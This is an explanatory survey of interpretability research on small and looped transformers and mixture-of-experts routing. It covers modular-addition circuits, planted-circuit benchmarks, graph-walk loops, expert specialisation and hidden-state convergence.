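The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is zero when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 4 and 1 + 7 have different answers, 2 and 8, but both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so one circle isn't enough to distinguish them.

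The Pizza formula predicts that a network limited to a single circle will fail for certain differences between a and b. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the fixed-attention network's embeddings to one circle, its accuracy fell to zero for those differences. Its overall accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three. In the network with ordinary attention, the difference between a and b didn't affect accuracy.

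For each isolated circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the fixed-attention network's scores. The Clock formula still explained about 75%, which is within the typical range for circuits in language models, even though it gets a central step of this network's algorithm wrong.

Zhong and colleagues then varied how far attention could depart from fixed weights. Networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock as attention became more flexible, and wider networks needed more flexibility before they switched. Some networks seemed to use Clock on some circles and Pizza on others. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that solved the task had circular embeddings. Others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and the paper leaves the methods these networks used largely unexplained.

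### How different are the algorithms?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that Clock, Pizza and the solutions in plain MLPs are versions of one strategy rather than different algorithms. The strategy resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In the networks, each neuron is active when the answer belongs to a set of numbers that lie close together on one circle, and combining several circles leaves only one possible answer. The number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

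McCracken and colleagues compare this to a search method that programmers can implement with different data structures. In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues compared the shapes that whole groups of neurons form across hundreds of circuits. They concluded that networks with fixed attention and networks with trainable attention use equivalent representations.

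Both sides can be partly right, because whether two networks use the same algorithm depends on how much detail we count as part of it. The shared strategy helps explain why these different networks use so few circles. But we need the more detailed description, which includes midpoints, to predict which sums the fixed-attention network will get wrong with a single circle.

A poorly chosen description can also make an orderly network look disorderly. Earlier researchers found that networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to use every frequency, and concluded that the networks' method was harder to interpret. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the wrong choice of coordinates. Modulo a prime, every nonzero number is a power of a suitable base, so numbers can be multiplied by adding their exponents. For example, modulo 7 with base 3, the number 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so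 their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Analysing a one-layer transformer in terms of these exponents left only a few frequencies and showed that the network's method was again addition on circles.

### Planting the right answer

Researchers who study models trained on modular addition know the correct sum but have to infer the model's algorithm. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) contains 86 small transformers with known circuits, down to which attention heads and MLP blocks belong to them. For 85 of these, Gupta and colleagues first used a tool called Tracr to compile short programs into transformer weights. Most weights in the compiled transformers are zero, which is unrealistic, so they trained new transformers to imitate them.

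Training repeatedly replaced a component's activations with those from another input. If the component belonged to the planted circuit, the new model's output had to change just as the original's did; otherwise, the output had to stay correct. The second requirement was essential because models trained without it could give perfect answers and still use components outside the circuit.

Gupta and colleagues then ran five circuit-discovery methods on 16 of the models and measured how well each method ranked true connections above false ones. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, did best overall. It clearly beat subnetwork probing, which uses gradients to learn which components to keep. A randomly chosen ACDC score was higher than a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score about 74% of the time. Simple attribution patching did poorly, but a version that averages gradients over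 several points between the two activations had results statistically indistinguishable from ACDC's.

The 2023 paper *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* ranks simple attribution patching above automated circuit discovery, the opposite of the InterpBench result. InterpBench has the advantage of checking circuits against planted ones, which the 2023 paper could not do in ordinary language models. However, Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in the InterpBench models, possibly because of how they trained them. This would put simple attribution patching at a disadvantage that it may not have in other models.

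Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that can't recover circuits in such simple models won't give faithful results in large ones. This is reasonable for methods in general, but less so when the failure may come from the training procedure. Success is also weaker evidence than it seems that a method will work on large models, since each small model runs only one algorithm and has no other tasks competing for the same neurons. The planted circuit may also be incomplete, because some components outside it affected the output under zero ablation, though not under mean ablation. Gupta and colleagues suggest this may be a fault of zero ablation, which many researchers consider unreliable.

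### One loop is not always one step

If a looped model runs the same layers eight times on a task with eight steps, each loop might carry out one step. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) tested this on graph walks in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*. The prompt lists ten nodes and where each one leads, then gives a starting node and a number of hops. If each node leads to the next in a cycle from 0 to 9, eight hops from node 0 lead to node 8.

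The models repeat a block of two layers either eight or six times, and training corrected only the final answer. Applying a model's output layer after every loop showed how far it had got. Five of the twelve eight-loop models advanced mainly one node per loop. Two advanced two nodes per loop, reached the answer early and stayed there, and the rest were less regular. Three of the five six-loop models advanced two nodes per loop, and another mixed steps of two and one. Each model uses the same layers in every loop, so differences between its loops must come from the hidden state that enters them.

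To test whether the state controls the step, Wu and colleagues took that mixed model after its six loops, when it should hold the answer to an eight-hop question. They froze all its layers and trained two linear maps to adjust the state before one more loop, one to make that loop advance by one node and the other by two. Without a map, the extra loop gave the next node in 48.2% of cases. The one-hop map raised this to 99.6%, and the two-hop map made the loop advance by two nodes in 98.2% of cases. These results are for one trained model, averaged over two versions of each map, on graphs that were not used to train the model or the maps.

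A trained map might do the computation itself, as in the random networks described earlier. This map changes each token's vector separately, so it can't look up a connection elsewhere in the prompt. But after six loops, the vector at the answer position may already contain information about the next node, and the map might only have to extract it. Wu and colleagues therefore looked at what happened inside the extra loop.

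They ran the model once with the one-hop map and once with the two-hop map, then copied only the attention patterns of the block's second layer from one run to the other. The receiving run kept its own values, the content that its heads could copy. In three models chosen because they showed both step sizes, copying two-hop patterns into the one-hop run raised the share of two-hop answers from 0.1% to 65.9%. Copying one-hop patterns into the two-hop run raised the share of one-hop answers from 0.5% to 78.5%. So the attention patterns account for much, but not all, of the choice between one step and two. In the model used for the 99.6% result, the shares reached only 45.4% and 60.9%.

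Another test separated where a head attends from the information it retrieves. Suppose node C leads to D in one graph and to E in another. Copying an attention pattern that points to C from a run on the first graph into a run on the second should make the model answer E, because the second run keeps its own content. Copying the head's whole output should make it answer D. The answers matched these predictions in 77.8% and 80.9% of cases, respectively.

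Control becomes less reliable when the maps are applied repeatedly. Two one-hop maps in a row reached the right node 93.6% of the time. A one-hop map followed by a two-hop map did so 65.3% of the time, and the reverse order 74.5%, although both orders should lead to the same node. On a new set of graphs, the third use of the one-hop map was right in 56.3% of cases and the third use of the two-hop map in 23.6%. By the eighth step of mixed sequences, accuracy was 10.1%, about chance for ten nodes.

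These maps had been trained for a single extra loop, but training for repeated use didn't solve the problem. In separate models with eight nodes, Wu and colleagues trained maps to advance one node per loop through loop 16. On single cycles held out from training, accuracy fell from 97.4% over loops 9 to 16 to 35.1% over loops 17 to 32.

The steps a map can select also depend on how the model was trained. Wu and colleagues trained five pairs of models, each pair from identical starting weights. They corrected one model in each pair only at the end and the other after every hop. With a one-hop map, the models corrected after every hop reached 100% accuracy, compared with 66.5% for those corrected only at the end. With a two-hop map, the models corrected after every hop reached only 13.2%, compared with 50.5% for the others. This supports their view that a map selects among steps the model has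 already learned, though the 50.5% accuracy suggests that the selection is often incomplete.

### The same test in a looped language model

Wu and colleagues repeated the attention experiment in Ouro, a looped language model with 2.6 billion parameters. The prompt describes a letter passing from person to person and asks who holds it after a given number of transfers. They lightly fine-tuned Ouro on prompts with one to four transfers, froze its weights, and then trained a linear map on prompts with one to eight. Of 256 questions with eight transfers, the model answered none correctly without the map and 251 with it.

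They then ran the model without the map but copied in the attention patterns of sixteen selected heads from the fourth loop of the run with the map. The model answered 248 of 256 questions correctly. It answered none correctly when they copied the values instead, or patterns from an unrelated graph, the wrong loop or other heads. The result is much clearer than in the small models and shows that the effect isn't limited to two-layer networks. But the researchers had trained Ouro on this artificial task and the map on questions of the same length, so we can't tell whether attention patterns control its loops in the same way on ordinary text.

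### A staircase through a permutation

Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, studied almost the same task and found a more regular picture. Their prompts list the connections of a 16-node cycle in shuffled order, and the model has to follow them for up to 15 hops. They compared a looped model that runs four layers eight times with an ordinary model of 32 layers, which has eight times as many parameters. The number of training runs that solved the task depended strongly on the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights:

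| Learning rate | Looped model | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 0.0003 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 0.0001 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

If Sesodia and colleagues had tried only the highest rate, the ordinary model would have looked incapable of the task. The ordinary model could also represent a solution, but looping made one easier to learn here.

To find out when each intermediate node appears, they trained linear classifiers, called probes, to identify it from the hidden state after every layer. In most looped models, the probes could identify the nodes one after another, at roughly one hop per loop when there were enough loops. A model with eight layers and only four loops fitted several hops into each loop. In the ordinary model, the probes typically found no intermediate node for about 25 layers, then found all of them within the last few.

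A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Sesodia and colleagues also copied in the hidden state from a walk that started at a different node. The model then finished that other walk. In two of three training runs, copying the state after the second loop was enough to change every answer, but the third run required copying it after the sixth.

Both studies find that the number of hops per loop is learned, and that models with fewer loops take larger steps. They differ on how regular the steps are, which may partly be because they measured them differently. Wu and colleagues read the nodes with the model's own output layer. When Sesodia and colleagues also tried this, it showed the walk's progress in only one training run for each number of loops, whereas probes found the intermediate nodes in most runs. A jump of two nodes in the output therefore doesn't prove that the model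 skipped the node in between.

Probes also can't always show how a model reaches its answer. One of Sesodia and colleagues' models answered 99% of eight-hop questions correctly, although the probes couldn't read the nodes for hops 2 to 7 at any point. The model may store those nodes in a form that a linear probe can't detect, or it may not compute them at all.

### Training a model to have small circuits

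Graph walks and clock sums are far from language. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI used a closer task, predicting Python code. They trained transformers on code and forced most weights to be zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. For each simple task they tested, they then removed as many parts as possible while keeping the model good at it. Averaged over the tasks, the remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

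One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the first MLP block, one neuron detects the opening quotation mark and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head later uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, which fits the split between where a head looks and what it copies. The model learned this algorithm in training, so there is no known algorithm to compare it with, and the evidence comes from ablation.

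Making the weights sparser at a fixed model size gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits easy to understand beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They also estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar capability.

### From small models to large ones

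Small models are good for disproving general claims. A single fixed-attention network shows that learning modular addition doesn't require the Clock algorithm, and two trained graph models show that a model's loops need not match reasoning steps. Small models can also show that a discovery method misses known circuits. Both kinds of result hold even if language models work differently.

A claim that large models use the same algorithms needs its own evidence. Nanda and colleagues could check every possible input, which nobody can do for a language model. They point out that their analysis took a lot of manual work on a model with a single circuit, and that larger models use more and larger circuits. Sesodia and colleagues mention that the pattern may not carry over to the looped model by Geiping and colleagues, where other researchers found only limited evidence of a chain of steps from loop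 to loop. Those researchers used output layers instead of probes, but the model also differed in its training, which used varying numbers of loops and text that has no known correct node at each step.

Small models also make it hard to see the difference between explaining a behaviour and predicting a capability. If a network only adds modulo 113, anyone who understands its algorithm also knows nearly everything it can do.

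## What routing records say about experts

A mixture-of-experts model divides its work among separate networks, called experts, so records of its routing may show what each expert is for. Researchers run a trained model on a large collection of text and log which experts each token goes to in every layer. They then look for what the tokens sent to the same expert have in common, such as a subject or a part of speech.

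Anyone interpreting routing records has to account for how common each kind of text is. If 30% of an expert's tokens come from computer code, that shows a preference for code only if code makes up less than 30% of all tokens in the collection.

### The same expert, but not necessarily the same computation

The router chooses an expert before that expert has computed anything. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) points out that a selected expert may still output a vector close to zero. Even a large output may have little to do with what the tokens sent to that expert have in common. For example, an expert could receive tokens from every subject and always raise the score of a closing bracket. The routing log would then show no pattern by subject, even though the expert has a clear function.

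A pattern in the log may also come from earlier parts of the model. Most routers multiply a token's vector by a matrix, so tokens with nearly the same vector get nearly the same scores. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick confirmed this in five models in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026). Tokens with different vectors sometimes got similar scores too. If medical texts share an expert, earlier layers may simply have given them similar vectors. Researchers have to intervene, for instance by removing the expert, to learn whether it contributes any medical knowledge.

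### Subjects, words or tasks

Findings differ on whether experts divide text by subject. The developers of Mixtral, an open model from December 2023, tested this on the Pile, a text collection with parts such as ArXiv, GitHub and PubMed. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) reports that the developers found little connection between subject and expert, and concluded that syntax mattered more. According to Wang and colleagues, the developers of OpenMoE, another early open model, found that routing depended mainly on the token and not on its context. The developers of OLMoE, an open model from 2024, found clearer preferences for particular subjects.

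More recent evidence for the token account is mixed. *Self-Routing* (2026) uses a model with a modified router and lists the 20 tokens that each expert receives most often. It finds patterns such as punctuation, function words and numbers. But these tokens are common in any text, so a list of the most frequent tokens is biased towards the token account.

Predicting the experts from the token alone is a better test. Lasy and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) with recall (the share of actual cases found) and has a maximum of 1. A lookup table scored 0.56 in one layer of OLMoE but only 0.30 in one layer of gpt-oss-20b. Wang and colleagues compared the experts that gpt-oss-20b used for the word "apple" in everyday and programming contexts, and found that they overlapped heavily in the first layer and less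 in later ones. Wang's team suspects that OpenMoE's routing ignored context because the model had not trained for long enough.

New evidence also supports the subject account. *What Gets Activated* (2026) identifies domain experts in Mixtral, DeepSeek and Qwen models, and reports better results from raising these experts' routing weights than from lowering them. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied the neurons within experts in six open models, including Qwen3.6 and GLM-4.7-Flash. They scored each neuron by the size of its contribution to the layer's output and selected the top 6.25% for each kind of text. Two samples of the same kind shared 58 to 74% of these neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15 to 24% and random sets would share about 6%.

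The important neurons for a domain were spread unevenly across experts that also served other domains. On average, 13 to 23% of experts contained 66 to 83% of the neurons selected for one domain only. In new text, these experts' share of the routing was 4 to 26 percentage points higher for their own domain than for others. The difference in overlap largely remained for tokens that occur in every domain, so vocabulary alone doesn't explain it. Format also matters, since multiple-choice questions and free text with similar content shared only about 35% of their neurons.

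Narrower patterns are harder to find. Wang and colleagues took solutions to 30 competition maths problems, written by 60 different models, and recorded how three mixture-of-experts models routed them. Solutions to the same problem by different models shared about 60% of their most-used experts, no more than solutions to different problems by the same model. All these texts are mathematics, so the result doesn't contradict the idea that some experts specialise broadly in that subject. But it suggests that the way a solution is written affects routing about as much as the problem it solves.

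Routing records also depend on whether the model is reading a prompt or generating text. In late layers of gpt-oss-20b, an exam question and an article about Wimbledon used almost the same experts while the model was reading them. Their routing diverged as the model generated an answer to the question, which a log of prompts alone would not have shown.

Herbst and colleagues argue that experts specialise in narrow tasks, such as completing chemical names or closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. They picked out the passages in which an expert added most to the residual stream and had a language model describe what the expert does. They then generated sentences to match the descriptions of 30 experts in OLMoE. The router consistently selected the matching expert on these sentences, and in most cases that expert was among the eight that most raised the score of the expected word.

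The router's choices are good evidence that the descriptions capture something. The ranking adds less evidence than it seems to, because OLMoE runs only eight of its 64 experts per token and the other 56 contribute nothing. The router left the expert out 80% of the time on sentences written for other experts. Random selection would leave it out 87.5% of the time, so this comparison doesn't show that the expert is specific to its task.

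### An expert as a mixture of unrelated features

Lasy and colleagues propose that each expert handles a mixture of unrelated, fine-grained features. A feature is a recognisable property of the input, such as "injury terms". They call this superposed specialisation, after superposition, the idea that a network can store more features than it has neurons by letting unrelated features share neurons. Text contains far more features than a layer has experts, so each expert has to handle many. Unrelated features are rarely active at the same time, so they could share an expert without interfering much.

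To test this, they used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to express a vector as a combination of a few active features out of many. The autoencoders for gpt-oss-20b each have 131,072 features, of which about 64 or 128 are active per token.

Lasy and colleagues then estimated which features lead the router to select each expert. An expert's margin is its score minus the score it has to beat. If experts A to D score 2, 1, 0 and −1 and the top two run, B has a margin of 1 over C, and C has a margin of −1 against B. They used gradients to estimate how much each active feature raises an expert's margin. For each expert, they ranked features by how much larger this estimate was when the router selected the expert than when it didn't, and they assigned each feature to at most one expert.

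The cluster test used the 20 highest-ranked features of each expert. A language model described each feature from the text that activated it most strongly, and an algorithm sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert had a single domain, its 20 features should all fall into one cluster. Twenty random features would occupy 50 × (1 − 0.98²⁰) ≈ 16.6 clusters on average. Each expert's features occupied an average of 11.3 clusters in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE.

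An expert's features are therefore more similar than random ones, but they are far from forming a single cluster. Expecting one cluster is too strict, though, because a broad subject such as medicine could easily take up several of the 50 clusters. The figure of 16.6 for random features is also uncertain because it assumes clusters of equal size. If the sizes are unequal, random features would occupy fewer clusters, so the experts may be closer to random than they appear.

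A separate test on gpt-oss-20b used 16 parts of the Pile. Some experts received far more text from GitHub or ArXiv than the size of those parts would predict, but most received text from each part roughly in proportion to its size. This is evidence against the idea that each expert serves one source, though the parts of the Pile are only a rough guide to subjects.

### What a score of 0.49 measures

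Next, Lasy and colleagues used the features to write a description of each expert. For 45 features per expert, they gave a language model passages in which the feature was active and the router selected the expert, and others in which the feature was active but the router did not select it. The model combined these into one description. The description of one expert in gpt-oss-20b covers injuries, technical notation, electronic components and the ends of brand names.

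A second language model then received the description and 100 new passages with some tokens highlighted. In 15 of them, the highlighted tokens had gone to the expert. In the other 85, the router had not selected the expert for any token. The model had to decide which passages matched the description. These are the average F1 scores:

| Basis of the prediction | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
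| Features (RouterInterp) | 0.492 | 0.602 |
| Passages where the expert's output is largest | 0.383 | 0.305 |
| The expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.299 | 0.342 |
| Always answering "yes" | 0.261 | 0.261 |

A score of 0.49 does not mean that the description explains 49% of routing. In a nearly identical version of the test on gpt-oss-20b, precision averaged 0.47 and recall averaged 0.64. An expert with those values would have about 10 of its 15 passages correctly identified and about 11 of the other 85 wrongly attributed to it. The test is also easier than predicting routing in full, which would mean naming which four of the 32 experts run for each token, and it doesn't measure what an expert does with the tokens it receives.

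The second row of the table uses the method of Herbst and colleagues, who reported scores above 0.8 for most experts. Their own test had equal numbers of matching and non-matching passages, so always answering "yes" would score 0.67. It also used passages in which the expert was especially active. An expert could have one recognisable function when its output is large, but also receive many other tokens to which it adds little.

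Describing features in words loses some information. Lasy and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict routing for individual tokens directly from the feature values. These scored 0.73 in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, and from 0.44 to 0.79 across the five layers tested. The remaining errors don't mean that routing is random, because the autoencoders lose some information and read the residual stream before the layer's attention heads have added to it, whereas the router reads it afterwards.

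### How load balancing separates similar tokens

If a router sends most tokens to a few experts, the others learn little and the busy ones slow the model down. Developers therefore often add a load-balancing loss to the training objective. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, give the usual formula for N experts:

loss = N Σ fᵢPᵢ

Here fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives it. With an even distribution, the loss is 1.

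A router might choose one of two experts, A or B, for each token in a batch of four code tokens and four poetry tokens. If it sends all the code to A and all the poetry to B, giving the chosen expert a probability of 0.9 each time, each expert gets half the tokens and an average probability of 0.5 over the whole batch. The loss is therefore 2 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 1.

Developers split a batch across many processors, and most training software calculates the loss separately on each small part, which often contains only one kind of text. For the four code tokens, the loss is 2 × (1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1) = 1.8.

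| Routing | Loss on code | Loss on poetry | Average of the parts | Loss on the whole batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code to A, poetry to B | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1 |
| Two tokens of each kind to each expert | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the software calculates the balancing loss on small parts of the data, training rewards the router for dividing code between the two experts. According to *Input Domain Aware MoE* (2025), tokens near the boundary between two experts may switch often because the balancing loss and the prediction task favour different experts. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) adds that the balancing loss depends only on routing statistics, not on the experts' outputs, so it can't favour a useful division over a harmful one.

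*Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) describes an alternative that adds a bias to each expert's score before selection. The bias lowers the scores of busy experts and raises those of idle ones. If a token scores 2.0 for expert A and 1.9 for expert B, biases of −0.1 and +0.1 move it to B.

Qiu and colleagues trained models that balanced expert use over different amounts of text. When models balanced over small parts of the batch, no expert had a selection frequency above 0.15 on code or maths. When they balanced over the whole batch, many experts exceeded 0.2 on maths, and the models also predicted text better, with perplexity falling from 7.38 to 7.20 in one comparison. Balancing over a small random sample from the whole batch worked almost as well, at 7.21, so the variety of the text matters rather than the number of tokens.

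This may explain part of the disagreement between the early studies. *OLMoE* (2024) had suggested that load balancing might be why earlier researchers found little specialisation, and Qiu and colleagues apply this explanation to Mixtral and OpenMoE. If they are right, a weak preference for subjects may be a result of a model's training rather than a general property of experts.

### Are the mixtures real?

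An expert that seems to combine injuries with electronic components may have a single function that nobody has properly described. Networks trained on modular multiplication also looked disorderly until someone chose better coordinates. Lasy and colleagues suggest that tokens could share an expert because they need similar processing, even if their subjects differ. Sorting feature descriptions by meaning wouldn't reveal such a similarity.

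The descriptions may also be inaccurate. An autoencoder can miss information that matters for routing, a language model can describe a feature badly, and the clustering can separate descriptions that belong together. In layer 16 of gpt-oss-20b, where the autoencoders reconstructed the vectors least accurately, the largest values in the vectors predicted routing better than the autoencoders' features did.

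The best evidence that experts respond to real mixtures of themes comes from comparing descriptions of them. When a language model was given whole passages that activated an expert in gpt-oss-20b, its descriptions scored 0.42, with a precision of only 0.30. Grouping the passages by feature raised precision to 0.47. If an expert had one obvious theme, whole passages should have been enough to find it. The passages could still have something less obvious in common, such as a shared processing step.

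The cluster test also needs a control. Researchers could take 20 features that clearly belong to one domain, such as medicine, and count their clusters the same way. If these features also fell into about 11 clusters, the result for experts would not be evidence of a mixture.

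## What happens to the hidden state inside a looped model

A router's choices are easy to log, even if they are hard to interpret, but a looped model has only vectors that change with every pass through the repeated layers. Researchers have studied whether these vectors stabilize and whether they can be read as steps of reasoning.

### The layout of four looped models

The looped model that Geiping and colleagues built, which they named Huginn, repeats only the layers between its opening and closing layers. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, compared it with three others:

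| Model | Opening layers | Repeated layers | Closing layers | Typical loops in training | Input added in every loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 2 | 4 | 2 | 32 | yes |
| Ouro 1.4B | 0 | 24 | 0 | 4 | no |
| Retrofitted Llama | 4 | 6 | 4 | 32 | yes |
| Parcae 770M | 6 | 6 | 6 | 8 | yes |

Ouro repeats its whole stack of layers. Researchers made the retrofitted Llama by turning the middle layers of an ordinary language model into a loop. Parcae restricts its update to keep the loop stable.

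Three of the models feed the processed input back in at the start of every loop. Huginn joins the current state and the output of the opening layers into one vector of double length, then uses a matrix to convert it back to the usual length. Geiping and colleagues compare the process to gradient descent, which starts from a random guess and improves it step by step. Each step needs the data to correct the current guess, so using the data only for the first guess would not be enough. Huginn starts from a random state, which is meant to make the result independent of the starting point.

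### When repeated updates settle

Blayney and colleagues describe one loop with a formula from the work on Parcae:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B e + R

Here x is the state, e is the input, and R is everything the attention heads and MLP blocks add. We can leave out R at first and use single numbers instead of vectors. If A is 0.5, Be is 1 and the state starts at 0, the next values are 1, 1.5 and 1.75, approaching 2. The value 2 is called a fixed point because the update leaves it unchanged (0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2).

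The distance to the fixed point halves in every loop, so the starting value soon has little effect. From 10, the state goes to 6, 4, 3 and 2.5, again approaching 2. The input has a lasting effect, since changing Be to 3 moves the fixed point to 6. If the model doesn't add the input again in each loop, the state shrinks to 0 whatever the text was. If A is 1 and Be is 1, the state grows by 1 in every loop and never settles.

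When the state is a vector, A is a matrix, and the linear part settles from any starting point if A's spectral radius, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below 1. Without re-injection, A copies the state forward, so its spectral radius is 1. Blayney and colleagues measured a spectral radius of 0.48 in the retrofitted Llama, and 0.45 and 0.52 in two models converted in the same way.

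This analysis doesn't apply to Huginn or Ouro, because both rescale the residual stream itself, and rescaling isn't linear. The spectral radius of Huginn's matrix, 0.24, therefore can't explain why the model settles. Even in Parcae and the retrofitted models, R can change the outcome. In the example above, if the layers added 0.7 times the state, the total factor would be 1.2 and the numbers would grow.

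Blayney and colleagues first tested untrained 12-layer models with random weights. Most arrangements of the normalisation steps led to a fixed point with re-injection, though Ouro's did not, and none did without re-injection.

### Three trained models settle and one drifts

They then ran the four trained models for 128 loops on 256 maths problems from GSM8K and measured how far each layer's output was from its value in the last loop. In Huginn, the retrofitted Llama and Parcae, the outputs came close to their last-loop values within a few loops, while Ouro's kept drifting. The change from one loop to the next became small in Ouro too, but that doesn't prove its outputs settle, since a sum such as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit even though its terms shrink towards zero.

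In a model that settles, the layers inside the block can still produce vectors very different from one another. Suppose the block always receives X and returns X. On every loop, its first layer turns X into Y, the second turns Y into Z, and so on until the last layer returns X. The state therefore follows the same closed path each time.

Geiping and colleagues saw the hidden states of some tokens circle or move steadily in one direction, but Blayney and colleagues found this for only about 0.02% of tokens in Huginn. A long system prompt describing the assistant's character raised the share to 0.14%. Both figures depend on thresholds that the researchers chose by inspecting plots.

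Attention patterns settle as the hidden state settles. Blayney and colleagues prove that an attention head's pattern changes between two loops by at most a constant times the change in the vectors it reads. Over eight loops, each layer's patterns were most similar to its own patterns in other loops. This was true even of Ouro, whose patterns changed in later loops.

### Does each loop resemble a whole model?

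In ordinary language models, early layers often combine information from many positions, and late layers tend to refine the prediction. To see whether a loop repeats this sequence, Blayney and colleagues gave each layer a mixing score, which measures how evenly its heads spread their attention. A head scores 0 if it attends to only one position and 1 if it attends equally to all available positions. A head that splits its attention equally between two of eight available positions scores log 2 / log 8, or about 0.33.

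They lined up the layers of one loop, plus any opening and closing layers, with the layers of an ordinary model and correlated the scores:

| Looped model | Ordinary model | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Retrofitted Llama | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.89 |
| Parcae 770M | Parcae trained with one loop | 0.81 |
| Ouro 1.4B | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.47 |
| Huginn | Llama 3.2 1B | −0.24 |

The two high correlations are less impressive than they look because most of the layers compared are opening and closing layers that never repeat (8 of 14 for the retrofitted Llama and 12 of 18 for Parcae). The retrofitted Llama also inherited its layers from the kind of model it resembles. Ouro has neither problem, and its correlation is only moderate, though it reaches 0.64 in the first loop.

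Blayney and colleagues attribute Huginn's result to its frequent rescaling. In ordinary models, a few extremely large values in the residual stream seem to drive the sequence of stages, and rescaling prevents them from forming. When they switched off the MLP block that produces these values in the retrofitted Llama, the model no longer resembled an ordinary one. This supports their explanation, although they tested it in a different model from Huginn.

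On multiple-choice science questions, linear probes trained to pick the correct answer from each layer's output generally did best in the middle of the block. The logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to an intermediate state, did best near the end. In Ouro's later loops, its accuracy fell in the early layers and then recovered. Ouro has no closing layers, so every loop ends with a state that is ready for output, and the next loop has to convert it back.

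### What an extra loop can add

Once the hidden state has settled, extra loops change neither the state nor the prediction. In a model whose state keeps drifting, they can hurt performance, and Ouro performs worse when it runs for more loops than it did in training.

Blayney and colleagues tested the role of stability by training small versions of Parcae in which a single number replaced the matrix A. They trained the models with at most 16 loops and tested them with up to 128. With A set to 0.25, perplexity and the layers' mixing scores stayed steady. With A set to 1, the state kept growing, the mixing scores drifted, and perplexity rose past 16 loops. Because the models otherwise had nearly the same design and training, this is better evidence for the role of stability than the comparison between Ouro and Huginn, which differ in many ways.

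However, a state can settle on a wrong answer, so stability isn't evidence that the model is making progress on a task. Stability also limits step-by-step work. If a model follows one connection in a graph per loop, its state has to keep changing until it reaches the target, so the model can't be carrying out a sixth step if its state stops changing after five loops. Huginn does show some progress before it settles, as probe accuracy on the science questions rose for about ten loops and then levelled off.

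In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a similar plateau on GSM8K, at very low accuracy. When they prompted Huginn to answer without written reasoning, it solved 3.1% of problems with four loops, 4.9% with 32 and 4.6% with 256. Blayney and colleagues say it remains unclear whether settling helps or restricts a model that has to reason.

### Two decoding tools, two pictures

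Lu and colleagues also tried to read Huginn's intermediate states. They used the logit lens and a second tool, the coda lens, which runs the closing layers before the output matrix. On 100 arithmetic questions, the two tools gave opposite results:

| Output of | Top tokens with the logit lens | Top tokens with the coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| First layer in the block | many numbers | words such as "answer" |
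| Fourth layer in the block | unrelated words such as "friendships" | almost only numbers |

Both columns describe the same vectors, so a researcher who used only the logit lens could wrongly conclude that the fourth layer erases the numbers. During training, the closing layers receive only the fourth layer's output, which may be why the coda lens works on that output and not on the first layer's.

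Lu and colleagues then looked for intermediate results. For 2 × 3 + 1, a model that works in steps should favour 6 first and 7 later. They selected 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly and whose results were single digits. They used each tool, in the layer where it worked best, to track the ranks of the intermediate result and the final answer. Both rose quickly in the first few loops, and the final answer generally ranked higher. In most examples, the order reversed at around the sixth loop, and they leave this reversal for future research.

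This is weak evidence either way. Lu and colleagues compared the two numbers with the word "the", but any digit should score higher than "the" in an arithmetic question. A digit that plays no part in the calculation would have been a better control. Both tools also detect the number only if the state resembles a prediction of "6", and the model could store it in another form. In the looped models trained to follow a cycle of nodes, probes often found intermediate nodes that the output layer did not reveal. Lu and colleagues accept that Huginn may reason in ways their tools can't detect.

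### A change that the output ignores

In most models, the length of the final hidden state can change a great deal without affecting the prediction, because the model normalises the vector before applying the output matrix. For example, normalisation turns both (3, 4) and (300, 400) into roughly (0.85, 1.13).

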